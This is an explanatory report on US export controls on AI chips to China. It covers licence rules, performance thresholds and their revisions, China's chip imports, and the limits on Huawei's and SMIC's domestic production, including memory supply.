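# US bans on selling AI training chips to China: do they reduce China's supply of computing power?

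## What do the US rules restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it has usually refused licences for the strongest ones. An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Computing power, or compute, is the arithmetic capacity of a group of these chips. China bought most of its AI chips abroad before the rules and can make only a limited number itself, so a ban on sales should leave its AI developers with less compute. But Chinese firms have smuggled chips, rented them in foreign data centres and bought weaker ones that the rules allow, and Chinese chip designers have increased their own output. The question here is how far these sources make up for the lost purchases.

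The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which limit exports to China. The Chinese government has also at times discouraged or blocked purchases of American chips that the US government was willing to allow, so a fall in sales to China may result from either government's policies.

### What an AI chip consists of

The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Like most leading AI chips, it is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die, about the size of a large postage stamp, does the calculating. Nvidia designs the die but owns no factories, so it is made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs).

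Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die and hold the numbers it is working on. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 trillion bytes from it every second. With ordinary memory, which is far slower, a fast logic die would spend most of its time waiting for data. The last step is packaging, which joins the die and the memory on a shared base with wiring finer than any circuit board can carry. A manufacturer has to master or buy all of this to make a working AI chip.

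Training a large model takes many chips. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by repeatedly adjusting them against a huge body of text or other data. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations is large but far from a record. An H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so a single one would need about 320 years to finish that run. Ten thousand of them could finish in twelve days if every chip ran at full speed throughout, but in practice they would take some weeks.

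Large models also need many chips because of the memory they take up. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That fills the memory of 25 H100s before counting anything else that training has to store. The chips therefore split the model and the data between them and exchange results at every step, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips' own speed. Nvidia's own link carries 900 gigabytes a second in and out of each H100, about seven times as much as the standard connector between a chip and the rest of its computer.

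### Why Washington chose chips

To justify the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. A year later, BIS (2023) put more weight on AI models themselves, arguing that the most capable ones could improve weapons design and help China towards its goal of surpassing the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

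The other aim, keeping the American lead in AI, is easier to find in outside accounts of the rules than in the rules themselves. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the policy as an effort to preserve that lead. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rules as part of an economic as well as military contest with China. BIS lists continued American technological leadership in its mission statement, but its 2023 rule cited that leadership mainly as a reason to keep the controls narrow, so that they would not hurt American companies more than necessary.

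The two aims need different tests. China's government can give its army first pick of the country's chips, so a shortage might slow commercial AI companies a good deal and weapons laboratories hardly at all. Total computing power, which this report examines, is therefore a better test of the second aim than of the first.

Chips are also easier to restrict than the other ingredients of AI. Researchers publish their algorithms, and anyone can copy software and data at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can, in principle, count, and developers need thousands of them. A handful of companies make all the best ones, using tools and software that come partly from the United States.

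The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed the rules at the whole country instead of only the army's suppliers because of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the government works to remove barriers between civilian industry and defence. BIS argued that this policy makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons, and that it had weakened older controls, which mostly applied only when a seller knew of a military use.

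### How a licence works

An exporter first finds its product's code on BIS's list of controlled goods. AI chips above certain limits are 3A090, and computers that contain them are 4A090. The exporter then checks whether that code needs a licence for the destination country. If it does, the exporter must get BIS's approval before shipping. In 2022, BIS expected its new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

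BIS reviews licence applications under a policy that it announces in advance. Under a "presumption of denial" it normally refuses them, under "case-by-case" review it weighs each one separately, and under a "presumption of approval" it normally grants them. An administration can therefore open or close the trade in a given chip by changing the review policy, without changing the technical limits. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without a licence under set conditions.

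A separate register, the Entity List, names companies and institutes that the US government considers a risk. A supplier may need a licence to sell them almost anything that falls under US export law. In October 2022 BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

Most AI chips never touch American soil. TSMC makes the logic die in Taiwan, and the finished product can go from Asia to a Chinese port directly. US law reaches that shipment through what lawyers call the foreign direct product rule. In the version that BIS wrote for AI chips in 2022, a chip from a foreign factory falls under US law if three things are true:

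- its performance is above the limits for AI chips;
- it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product;
- the seller knows that it is going to China, or into a computer that is going there.

TSMC's plants depend on American machines and design software, so the second condition holds for every advanced chip it makes, whatever the designer's nationality. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the limits by designing its own chip and having TSMC make it.

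A foundry may struggle to tell what it is making, since a customer can describe a die for an AI chip as something else. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which is aimed at foundries and packaging companies. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip for data centres if its designer lacks approved or authorised status, and the manufacturer has to overcome that presumption. In November 2026 BIS cut back the ways a manufacturer can do this.

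### Total processing performance

BIS measures the speed of a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist almost entirely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits in each number. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the results for the two formats comparable. Where formats still give different results, BIS uses the highest.

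For the H100, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure carries an asterisk. It assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and in the footnote to an earlier datasheet Nvidia (2024) puts the speeds at half as much without it. BIS leaves sparsity out. The H100 therefore does 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second, and since the datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, the factor of 2 is in there too:

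1,979 × 8 = 15,832

People usually round this to 16,000. The 16-bit format gives the same result (half of 1,979, times 16). The 64-bit format, which scientists use for simulations, gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, and BIS ignores this figure because it is lower.

Under the rule of November 2026, sellers need a licence for AI chips that will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. At 16,000 TPP per H100, the limit equals 750 H100s, the same number that The Vanguard USA (2026) gives, citing the technology site TechCrunch. It also equals 750 of Nvidia's later H200s, which calculate at the same speed. At full speed, 750 of either chip would need about five months for the 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run described above.

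### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The first rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its processing speed, which BIS then measured in "bits × TOPS" and now calls TPP, had to be at least 4,800. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, counting traffic in both directions but not the connection to memory. The H100 easily exceeded both thresholds. But a designer could keep the H100's full processing speed, slow the links to just under 600 gigabytes a second, and sell the chip in China without a licence.

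As a backstop, the same rule required a licence for a wider range of chips and computers when the seller knew they were meant for a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the space of a small warehouse. By Nvidia's figures, about 1,500 H100s would meet this definition.

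Designers did make use of the gap. According to Reuters, the 2023 revision was meant to stop Nvidia and others from selling products engineered to fall just below the earlier limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote at the time that some chips outside the 2022 limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones inside. It dropped the test for links entirely and brought in a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die in square millimetres. (Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the limits since November 2023 have been these:

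| Code | TPP | Performance density | What a sale to China needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

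Advance notice is a licence exception. The exporter tells BIS about the sale, and officials have 25 days in which to object.

Chips that do the same amount of arithmetic can fall under different rules in the table if their dies differ in size. Take three hypothetical chips, each with a TPP of 2,000. If the die measures 300 square millimetres, the density is 6.7 and the exporter needs a licence that BIS will normally refuse. At 500 square millimetres, the density is 4.0 and advance notice is enough. At 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5 and the exporter can ship freely.

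BIS said it limited density to stop Chinese buyers from getting around a limit on speed by combining many small chips. Eight chips, each with a TPP of 2,000, match one H100. The density limit makes this expensive because the only small chips left unrestricted use a lot of silicon for their speed. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 and a density just under 3.2 still needs neither a licence nor notice, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within those limits.

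The rules are looser for chips made for gaming and other consumer uses. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from the limits, and sellers of more powerful ones need only give advance notice.

In 2023, BIS also extended the licence requirement from sales to China to sales to a much longer list of countries, including much of the Middle East, with a presumption of approval for most of them. It did so after learning from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres outside China. If a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the purchase needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial, even when the chips are going to a third country. The 2023 rule did not specify whether a Chinese company could rent chips that belonged to someone else.

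### The H100-equivalent and its weakness

China's stock of chips is a mix of Nvidia's best products, weaker versions Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Chinese designs such as Huawei's. To add them up, analysts convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. For most chips, dividing the TPP by 15,832 gives much the same answer, so a chip exactly at the 4,800 limit is worth about 0.3 of an H100. A total also needs a date, because it can be either the stock held on a certain day or the amount added over a year, and the two are easy to confuse.

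The H100-equivalent is a convenient but rather crude unit, since it measures only theoretical peak arithmetic speed. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. If a program needs fewer operations than that for each byte, the logic die sits idle for part of the time, and a faster die would not help. The H100 NVL, a variant for servers that run trained models, has 16 per cent less peak speed than the standard H100 but reads its memory 16 per cent faster. It counts as only 0.84 of an H100, yet it should be faster than the standard chip on work limited by memory speed, which often includes producing text with a trained model.

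The calculation also leaves out software. Nvidia has spent almost two decades developing programs that divide a computation among the parts of a chip and among thousands of chips, and most AI developers write their code for those programs. A rival chip with the same peak speed but poorer software gets less done, and developers who switch to it first have to rewrite and debug a lot of code. H100-equivalents therefore probably overstate what Chinese chips contribute today. It is hard to say by how much, but the gap should shrink as the software improves.

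### Timeline

- October 2022: BIS published the first rule on 7 October. Its limits on AI chips took effect on 21 October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced.
- October 2023: BIS released the new limits on speed and density, which caught chips that makers had designed to fall just below the old ones. They took effect on 17 November.
- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, as described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), and so went after a part that Chinese chipmakers need for their own products.
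- January 2025: in its last days the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. No government ever enforced it.
- April 2025: the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.
- January 2026: BIS moved the H200, a chip well above the 2023 limits, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The first licences followed in the spring.
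- November 2026: BIS restricted remote access, the renting of chips in foreign data centres by Chinese companies, and required licences for five more countries from which it feared smuggling.

The worldwide rule of January 2025, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted countries into tiers, with few restrictions for close allies and limits on quantity for most others. It would also have controlled the export of the parameters of some advanced AI models. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through countries where no licence was required. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested, and in May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them and would write a replacement.

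The replacement took eighteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal also removes the control on model parameters and the special authorisations that BIS had created for foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept one part of the old rules, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. During those eighteen months, companies in Singapore whose owners were not based in China or another embargoed country could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. Reuters link the growth of data centres there to that gap, because Chinese firms could rent the chips to train and run their models.

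## Where did China's advanced chips come from before the rules?

Before October 2022, China bought most of its advanced chips abroad. American companies designed a large share of them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea made them. AI chips were a very small part of the enormous trade in chips of all kinds.

### The import bill

In 2021, the last full year before the rules, China imported $432.5 billion worth of chips and exported $153.8 billion worth, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company. The World Bank's *China Trade Summary* has almost the same import figure, compared with $258.5 billion for crude oil. Chips were China's largest import, at about a sixth of the total. The customs value of chip imports in 2022 was $416 billion, according to Statista's *Import value of integrated circuits (IC) in China*. Statista calls that a 15 per cent fall, but the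 drop from the 2021 value is about 4 per cent.

China's chip imports dipped in 2023 and were rising again in 2024, when they were still twice as high as its exports, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Exports came to about $159 billion that year, so imports must have exceeded $300 billion. Exports then grew to $201.9 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chips Drive China's Electronics Exports* (2026). Chip imports rose 56.6 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, the latest customs figure, which was given at an official briefing in Beijing and reported by 黃 (2026) in *【數據解讀】海關：首三季中國進口存儲部件增1.5倍，集成電路增57%*. Higher prices probably account for some of that rise.

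For the split by origin, the trade-data site OEC has these figures for 2022:

| Origin | Chips sold to China, 2022 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 57.5 | 25% |
| Mainland China | 51 | 22% |
| South Korea | 50.3 | 22% |
| Singapore | 15 | 6% |
| Malaysia | 12.5 | 5% |
| Everywhere else | 45.7 | 20% |
| Total | 232 | 100% |

China appears in its own list of suppliers because chips made there often leave the mainland, typically for Hong Kong, and then return. Excluding these chips, Taiwan and South Korea supplied about 60 per cent of the total.

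The total is only a little over half the customs figure, so the shares are more useful than the dollar amounts. Shipments through Hong Kong may explain part of the gap. In 2023 Taiwan sent $50.8 billion of chips to Hong Kong and $47.7 billion to the mainland, according to OEC. If statisticians count chips bound for mainland buyers as sales to Hong Kong, they understate what the mainland gets from Taiwan, perhaps by half.

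China and Hong Kong took an average of 57 per cent of Taiwan's exports of chips and data-processing units from 2017 to 2022, but only 30.9 per cent in 2025, according to Voronoi, a data-graphics site. The American share rose from 4 per cent to 29.7 per cent. Taiwan's exports were growing fast because of AI, so China's smaller share need not mean that it bought less. Japan's chip exports to China rose 47.9 per cent in 2025 to $28.7 billion. Caixin Global's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) links the rise to AI demand, which raised both the sales and the prices of parts such as flash memory.

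### Why customs data cannot measure AI chips

Customs officers count a washing machine controller worth a few cents under the same broad heading as a processor that costs more than $10,000. They record where a chip was made or packaged, not who designed it, so the United States hardly appears in the list of origins. Many AI chips enter China under other headings, because a complete server counts as a computer and a GPU on a circuit board usually counts as a computer part.

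China's trade deficit in chips is a poor measure of how much the country depends on others for the chips it uses itself. Foreign companies' factories in China add to its exports. DIGITIMES estimates that Samsung made more than 40 per cent of its flash memory in China, and that SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory company, made a similar share of its main memory there. Many imported chips also soon leave the country inside phones and laptops.

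Just before the rules, the Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) estimated that Chinese companies could make only about 6 per cent of the chips that the country's consumer electronics industry needed, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, supplied 70 per cent of the rest. The 70 per cent figure looks high unless it excludes memory chips, because South Korea's chip sales to China are nearly as large as Taiwan's in the trade data.

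According to Nvidia's accounts, China accounted for 19 per cent of the company's $15 billion in data-centre revenue, or about $2.9 billion, in the financial year that ended in January 2023. That is less than 1 per cent of China's chip imports in 2022, so the customs total would hardly have changed if the trade in AI chips had stopped completely. In 2026, China's chip imports rose by more than half while Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

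### The layers of one chip

Before the rules, the AI chip that Chinese companies bought most was Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020. Nvidia designed it in the United States and wrote the software that developers use to program it. TSMC made the logic die in Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory came mainly from South Korea. In its annual report, Nvidia (2024) names the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron as memory suppliers. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) do much of the final assembly. The Chinese buyers included cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

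Chinese customs would identify an advanced chip as a Taiwanese product, or perhaps as a Malaysian or Chinese one if it had been built into a server in one of those countries. Customs would not see the American design that made the chip worth buying.

A Chinese company could replace one of these layers and still depend on the others. Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI chip from 2019, could do 256 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, not far below the A100's 312 trillion. These figures come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. But Huawei relied on TSMC to make its chips until US restrictions cut it off. Another Chinese company, Biren, announced a chip in 2022 that on paper was slightly faster than the H100. Export rules kept Biren from getting TSMC's silicon, so it never made the chip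 in large quantities.

BIS seems to have based its first limits, 4,800 for speed and 600 for links, on the A100. The chip does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a total processing performance of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes a second. The rule covered the A100 because the chip was slightly over the speed limit and exactly at the link limit.

The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s, or 62,000 H100-equivalents, over roughly two years before the rules. It also counts about 3,000 units of a rival chip from the American company AMD, equivalent to fewer than 600 H100s. ChinaTalk considers these the least certain of its figures for legal purchases, because Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide and outsiders have to guess how many went to China. The chips Nvidia later designed only for Chinese customers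 are easier to count.

### Nvidia's share of China, and China's share of Nvidia

Blablová and Rahman estimate that Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before the controls. They do not explain how they reached this number, and their note for it cites only a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the share had dropped to 50 per cent by May 2025. Huang was lobbying against the controls around that time, so he had a reason to stress how much Nvidia had lost.

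Other evidence makes the estimate believable, though. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models they studied, released between 2017 and 2024, on Western hardware. Some of these were joint projects with American, British or Australian institutions, which could use their own chips, but a clear majority of the remaining models also relied on Nvidia. In January 2024, iFlytek, a Chinese speech and language company, released what was reportedly the first model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The study counted models rather than chips, and a company might run its finished models on weaker Chinese processors while saving its Nvidia chips for training. Even so, Chinese chips are unlikely to have had much of the training market in 2022.

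Nvidia and China depended on each other, though China was the more dependent. In August 2023 Nvidia told investors that China had historically made up 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to moomoo's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. That is the best figure for the period before the rules, because the 19 per cent for the year to January 2023 includes months after they began.

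Nvidia has since switched from assigning sales to countries by the customer's billing address to assigning them by the location of the customer's headquarters, according to its *Segment Information*. Both methods cover all products, including graphics cards for games.

| Year ending | China's share of data-centre revenue | China, all products, by billing address | China, all products, by customer headquarters |
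|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | not given | $7.1bn (26% of total) | not given |
| January 2023 | 19% | $5.8bn (21%) | not given |
| January 2024 | 14% | $10.3bn (17%) | $12.3bn (20%) |
| January 2025 | not given | not given | $25.0bn (19%) |
| January 2026 | not given | not given | $19.7bn (9%) |

Nvidia's data-centre sales to China more than doubled, from $2.9 billion the year before to about $6.7 billion in the year to January 2024, but China's share of its data-centre revenue fell to 14 per cent because sales elsewhere grew even faster. The share fell late in that year, after the second round of rules. In the last quarter it was in the mid single digits, as Fortune (2024) also reported, and Nvidia had received no licences for the restricted chips.

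The headquarters method can also miscount the chips that reach China. If a Chinese company buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia, Nvidia counts the sale as Chinese although the chips never enter China. If a Taiwanese server maker buys the chips and sells the finished machines in China, Nvidia counts the sale as Taiwanese.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Some American analysts wanted to protect this dependence. Khan and Flynn (2020) made the case in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, two and a half years before the rules. Both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They worried that China would learn to make advanced chips itself. As long as China had to import them, the countries that made them could refuse to supply a weapons laboratory or a surveillance agency while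 still selling to everyone else. If China had its own advanced factories, it could ignore such refusals.

Khan and Flynn argued that the best place to act was one step further back in the supply chain, at the machines that make chips. In 2019, 94 companies had or planned factories for chips with transistors of 180 nanometres, an old technology, or smaller, but only three could make or planned to make 5-nanometre chips. The supply of machines was even more concentrated. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sold over 90 per cent of chipmaking equipment, and China made about 2 per cent. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. So the three governments acting together could stop China from building advanced factories, and Khan and Flynn thought China could not replace the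 machines for the foreseeable future.

Khan and Flynn cited Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company that was starting up a $6 billion factory in 2018, as evidence that this could work. The United States restricted sales to it, American and Dutch suppliers pulled out their engineers, and production halted. Khan and Flynn expected something similar to happen slowly across the country if the three governments refused to sell or service machines for transistors of 45 nanometres and below. In their projection, Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Weighted by transistor count, which gives advanced factories more weight, it would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent.

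Those numbers are rough, according to the paper's notes. The data count some production that companies had only planned, and assume that every site makes only its most advanced type of chip. The projection also depends on Chinese engineers being unable to keep old machines running over the long term.

Khan and Flynn wanted the equipment controls first because of import substitution, in which a country replaces foreign goods with its own. If the United States banned chip sales while China could still buy the machines, Chinese companies would have to order from Chinese factories. The factories would gain customers they could not otherwise have won and spend the money on more foreign machines, so the ban would fund Chinese production that could replace the banned chips. If the equipment controls came first, Chinese factories could not expand to meet the demand. Khan and Flynn therefore recommended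 that democracies keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use, and warned that wider chip controls "may be inadvisable" until the equipment controls had worked.

If BIS is right about military-civil fusion, selling chips to Chinese companies for "peaceful commercial use" while denying them to the army is much harder than Khan and Flynn supposed.

### What happened instead

The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* describes how Washington restricted chips and chipmaking technology at the same time in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Letting China Dominate Legacy Chip Production Would Be a Catastrophic Mistake*. Chinese chip designers and factories therefore gained captive customers before the equipment controls had time to work.

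China also kept importing chipmaking equipment, so the cut-off Khan and Flynn had in mind never happened. It imported $47.1 billion of this equipment in 2024, including $14.3 billion from Japan, according to Chinese customs data in TrendForce (2025), a market research company's news service. These totals do not show that China was getting the machines it most wanted, because most of the world's chipmaking equipment is for older kinds of chip.

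Customs figures understate the American part of this trade too. China's direct imports of equipment from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But according to TrendForce, the three leading American toolmakers took in nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. They have moved much of their production to Singapore and Malaysia, and China's equipment imports from both countries reached records in 2025.

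Opponents of the chip ban now also use the dependence argument. *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, a 2025 opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, called for selective licensing, arguing that a total embargo would speed up Chinese self-sufficiency and deprive Washington of its influence. Khan and Flynn also favored continuing to sell China chips, but not the machines used to make them.

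## How many AI chips can China make itself, and what limits it?

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, according to a model that Epoch AI published in September. On paper, they can do as much arithmetic as 880,000 H100s, which is under 4 per cent of what Nvidia will produce that year. Huawei has buyers for more chips than it can make, and its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies are only starting to produce HBM, and since the end of 2024 American rules have kept foreign companies from selling China the kinds that AI chips need.

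### Output follows the scarcest part

An AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, takes two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. The number of chips Huawei can finish therefore depends on whichever part runs out first:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good logic dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

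Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. If Huawei has 2 million good dies and 4 million stacks, it has enough dies for 1 million chips but enough stacks for only 500,000. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent, which would leave Huawei with 400,000 working chips. Another million dies would not raise that number, but another 800,000 stacks would add 80,000 chips. If the packaging plants cannot handle that many chips, their capacity becomes the limit.

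The rule is looser in practice because a company can stockpile parts before a ban and keep producing for a year or more afterwards. Designers can also switch to different parts, as Huawei did in 2026 with a chip that seems to use no HBM.

### Logic dies

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes the logic dies for Huawei's newest chips. Its main weakness is lithography. TSMC prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, but export controls keep the machines that do this out of China. SMIC uses older machines whose deep ultraviolet light has a much longer wavelength, so it prints a single fine layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, which makes production slower and more expensive.

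SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process behind Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser and thinks a Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is unlikely before 2030, so TSMC's processes should stay roughly twice as dense until then.

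SMIC also loses more of what it prints. Defects land on every wafer (the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints its dies), and a large die is more likely to catch one than a small die. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A that escape is

yield = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip measures 137 square millimetres. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of those dies worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The 70 per cent is an assumption, but the effect of die size on yield helps to explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At the defect density in the phone example, yield would rise from 18 to 35 per cent. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143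 of the smaller ones, so the number of good dies per wafer would rise from about 14 to about 50.

Huawei gave up speed to do this. Its 2026 chip, the 950, is rated to do half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, compared with about 0.8 times as much for its 2025 chip, the 910C.

But SMIC is adding capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's output of dies for Huawei to grow about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

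### The controls on chipmaking machines

In October 2022, BIS's first rule restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China, because if China could make advanced chips, it would not need to import them. The rule also limited the help Americans could give Chinese factories in making such chips. BIS restricted more machines in October 2023 and December 2024.

The third round, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended American jurisdiction to some foreign-made chipmaking tools if their makers use American technology, or if the tools contain chips that could not have been produced without it. It also clarified that a software key that unlocks a controlled product needs the same licence as the product itself. A companion rule added more Chinese chip factories and toolmakers to the Entity List. BIS said the new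 rules were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips.

These controls explain why SMIC's dies are sparse and expensive. They have not stopped SMIC from improving, because it can still do a lot with deep ultraviolet machines and buy many tools for less advanced steps.

### Chinese designs made in Taiwan

Huawei got the logic dies for many of its AI chips from TSMC rather than SMIC. According to the US House Select Committee on China, Huawei obtained millions of these Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 through Sophgo, which the committee calls a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the wafers were worth roughly $500 million.

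Epoch AI's figures for memory use roughly indicate how many dies Huawei needed. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 of the 910B, which has one logic die, and 610,000 of the 910C, which has two. That is about 1.5 million dies in finished chips, or 1.9 million including packaging losses. SMIC made some of these dies, so the figures do not show how many came from Taiwan. But a teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Because the parts of such a chip that are hardest to make are foreign, counting all of Huawei's 2025 output as domestic production would exaggerate what Chinese factories could do, even though the chip is designed and assembled in China.

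In January 2025 the US government responded with the foundry rule, which presumes that advanced logic dies are restricted AI chips. The rule also requires foundries to vet new customers more closely and to report more about those with a higher risk of diversion (Federal Register, 2025).

The rule left some ways around the presumption. A packaging company with American approval could clear a chip quickly, and the Korean newspaper Electronic Times calls this the usual fast track for designers in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS sharply narrowed this route in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies abroad. The article says Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies, which handle some of this work, are likely to suffer.

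Whether a foundry can still clear a chip now depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, according to Morrison Foerster. Holland & Knight says designers from outside Taiwan and certain groups of countries friendly to the United States can no longer become "authorised". This excludes Israeli designers, among others, unless they already have approved status. The House committee had also warned that BIS guidance did not make clear whether a foundry could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the checks. That is close to what happened with Sophgo. The November rule seems to settle this, because foundries now need a licence if the designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever the dies are going.

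The tightening mainly makes the scheme harder to repeat, which leaves Huawei more dependent on SMIC, though Huawei keeps the dies it already has.

### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack consists of several thin memory dies, often eight or twelve, with thousands of tiny vertical connections running through them. One bad layer can ruin the stack. With eight layers, about 72 per cent of stacks work if each layer succeeds 96 per cent of the time, but only about 27 per cent work if each layer succeeds 85 per cent of the time.

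SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A US rule issued on 2 December 2024 put HBM under the same export-control heading as AI chips, 3A090, and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. The rule covers Korean memory as well as American because the Korean makers use American technology. BIS reasoned that HBM supplies the memory speed that advanced AI needs, and linked it to military and intelligence uses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

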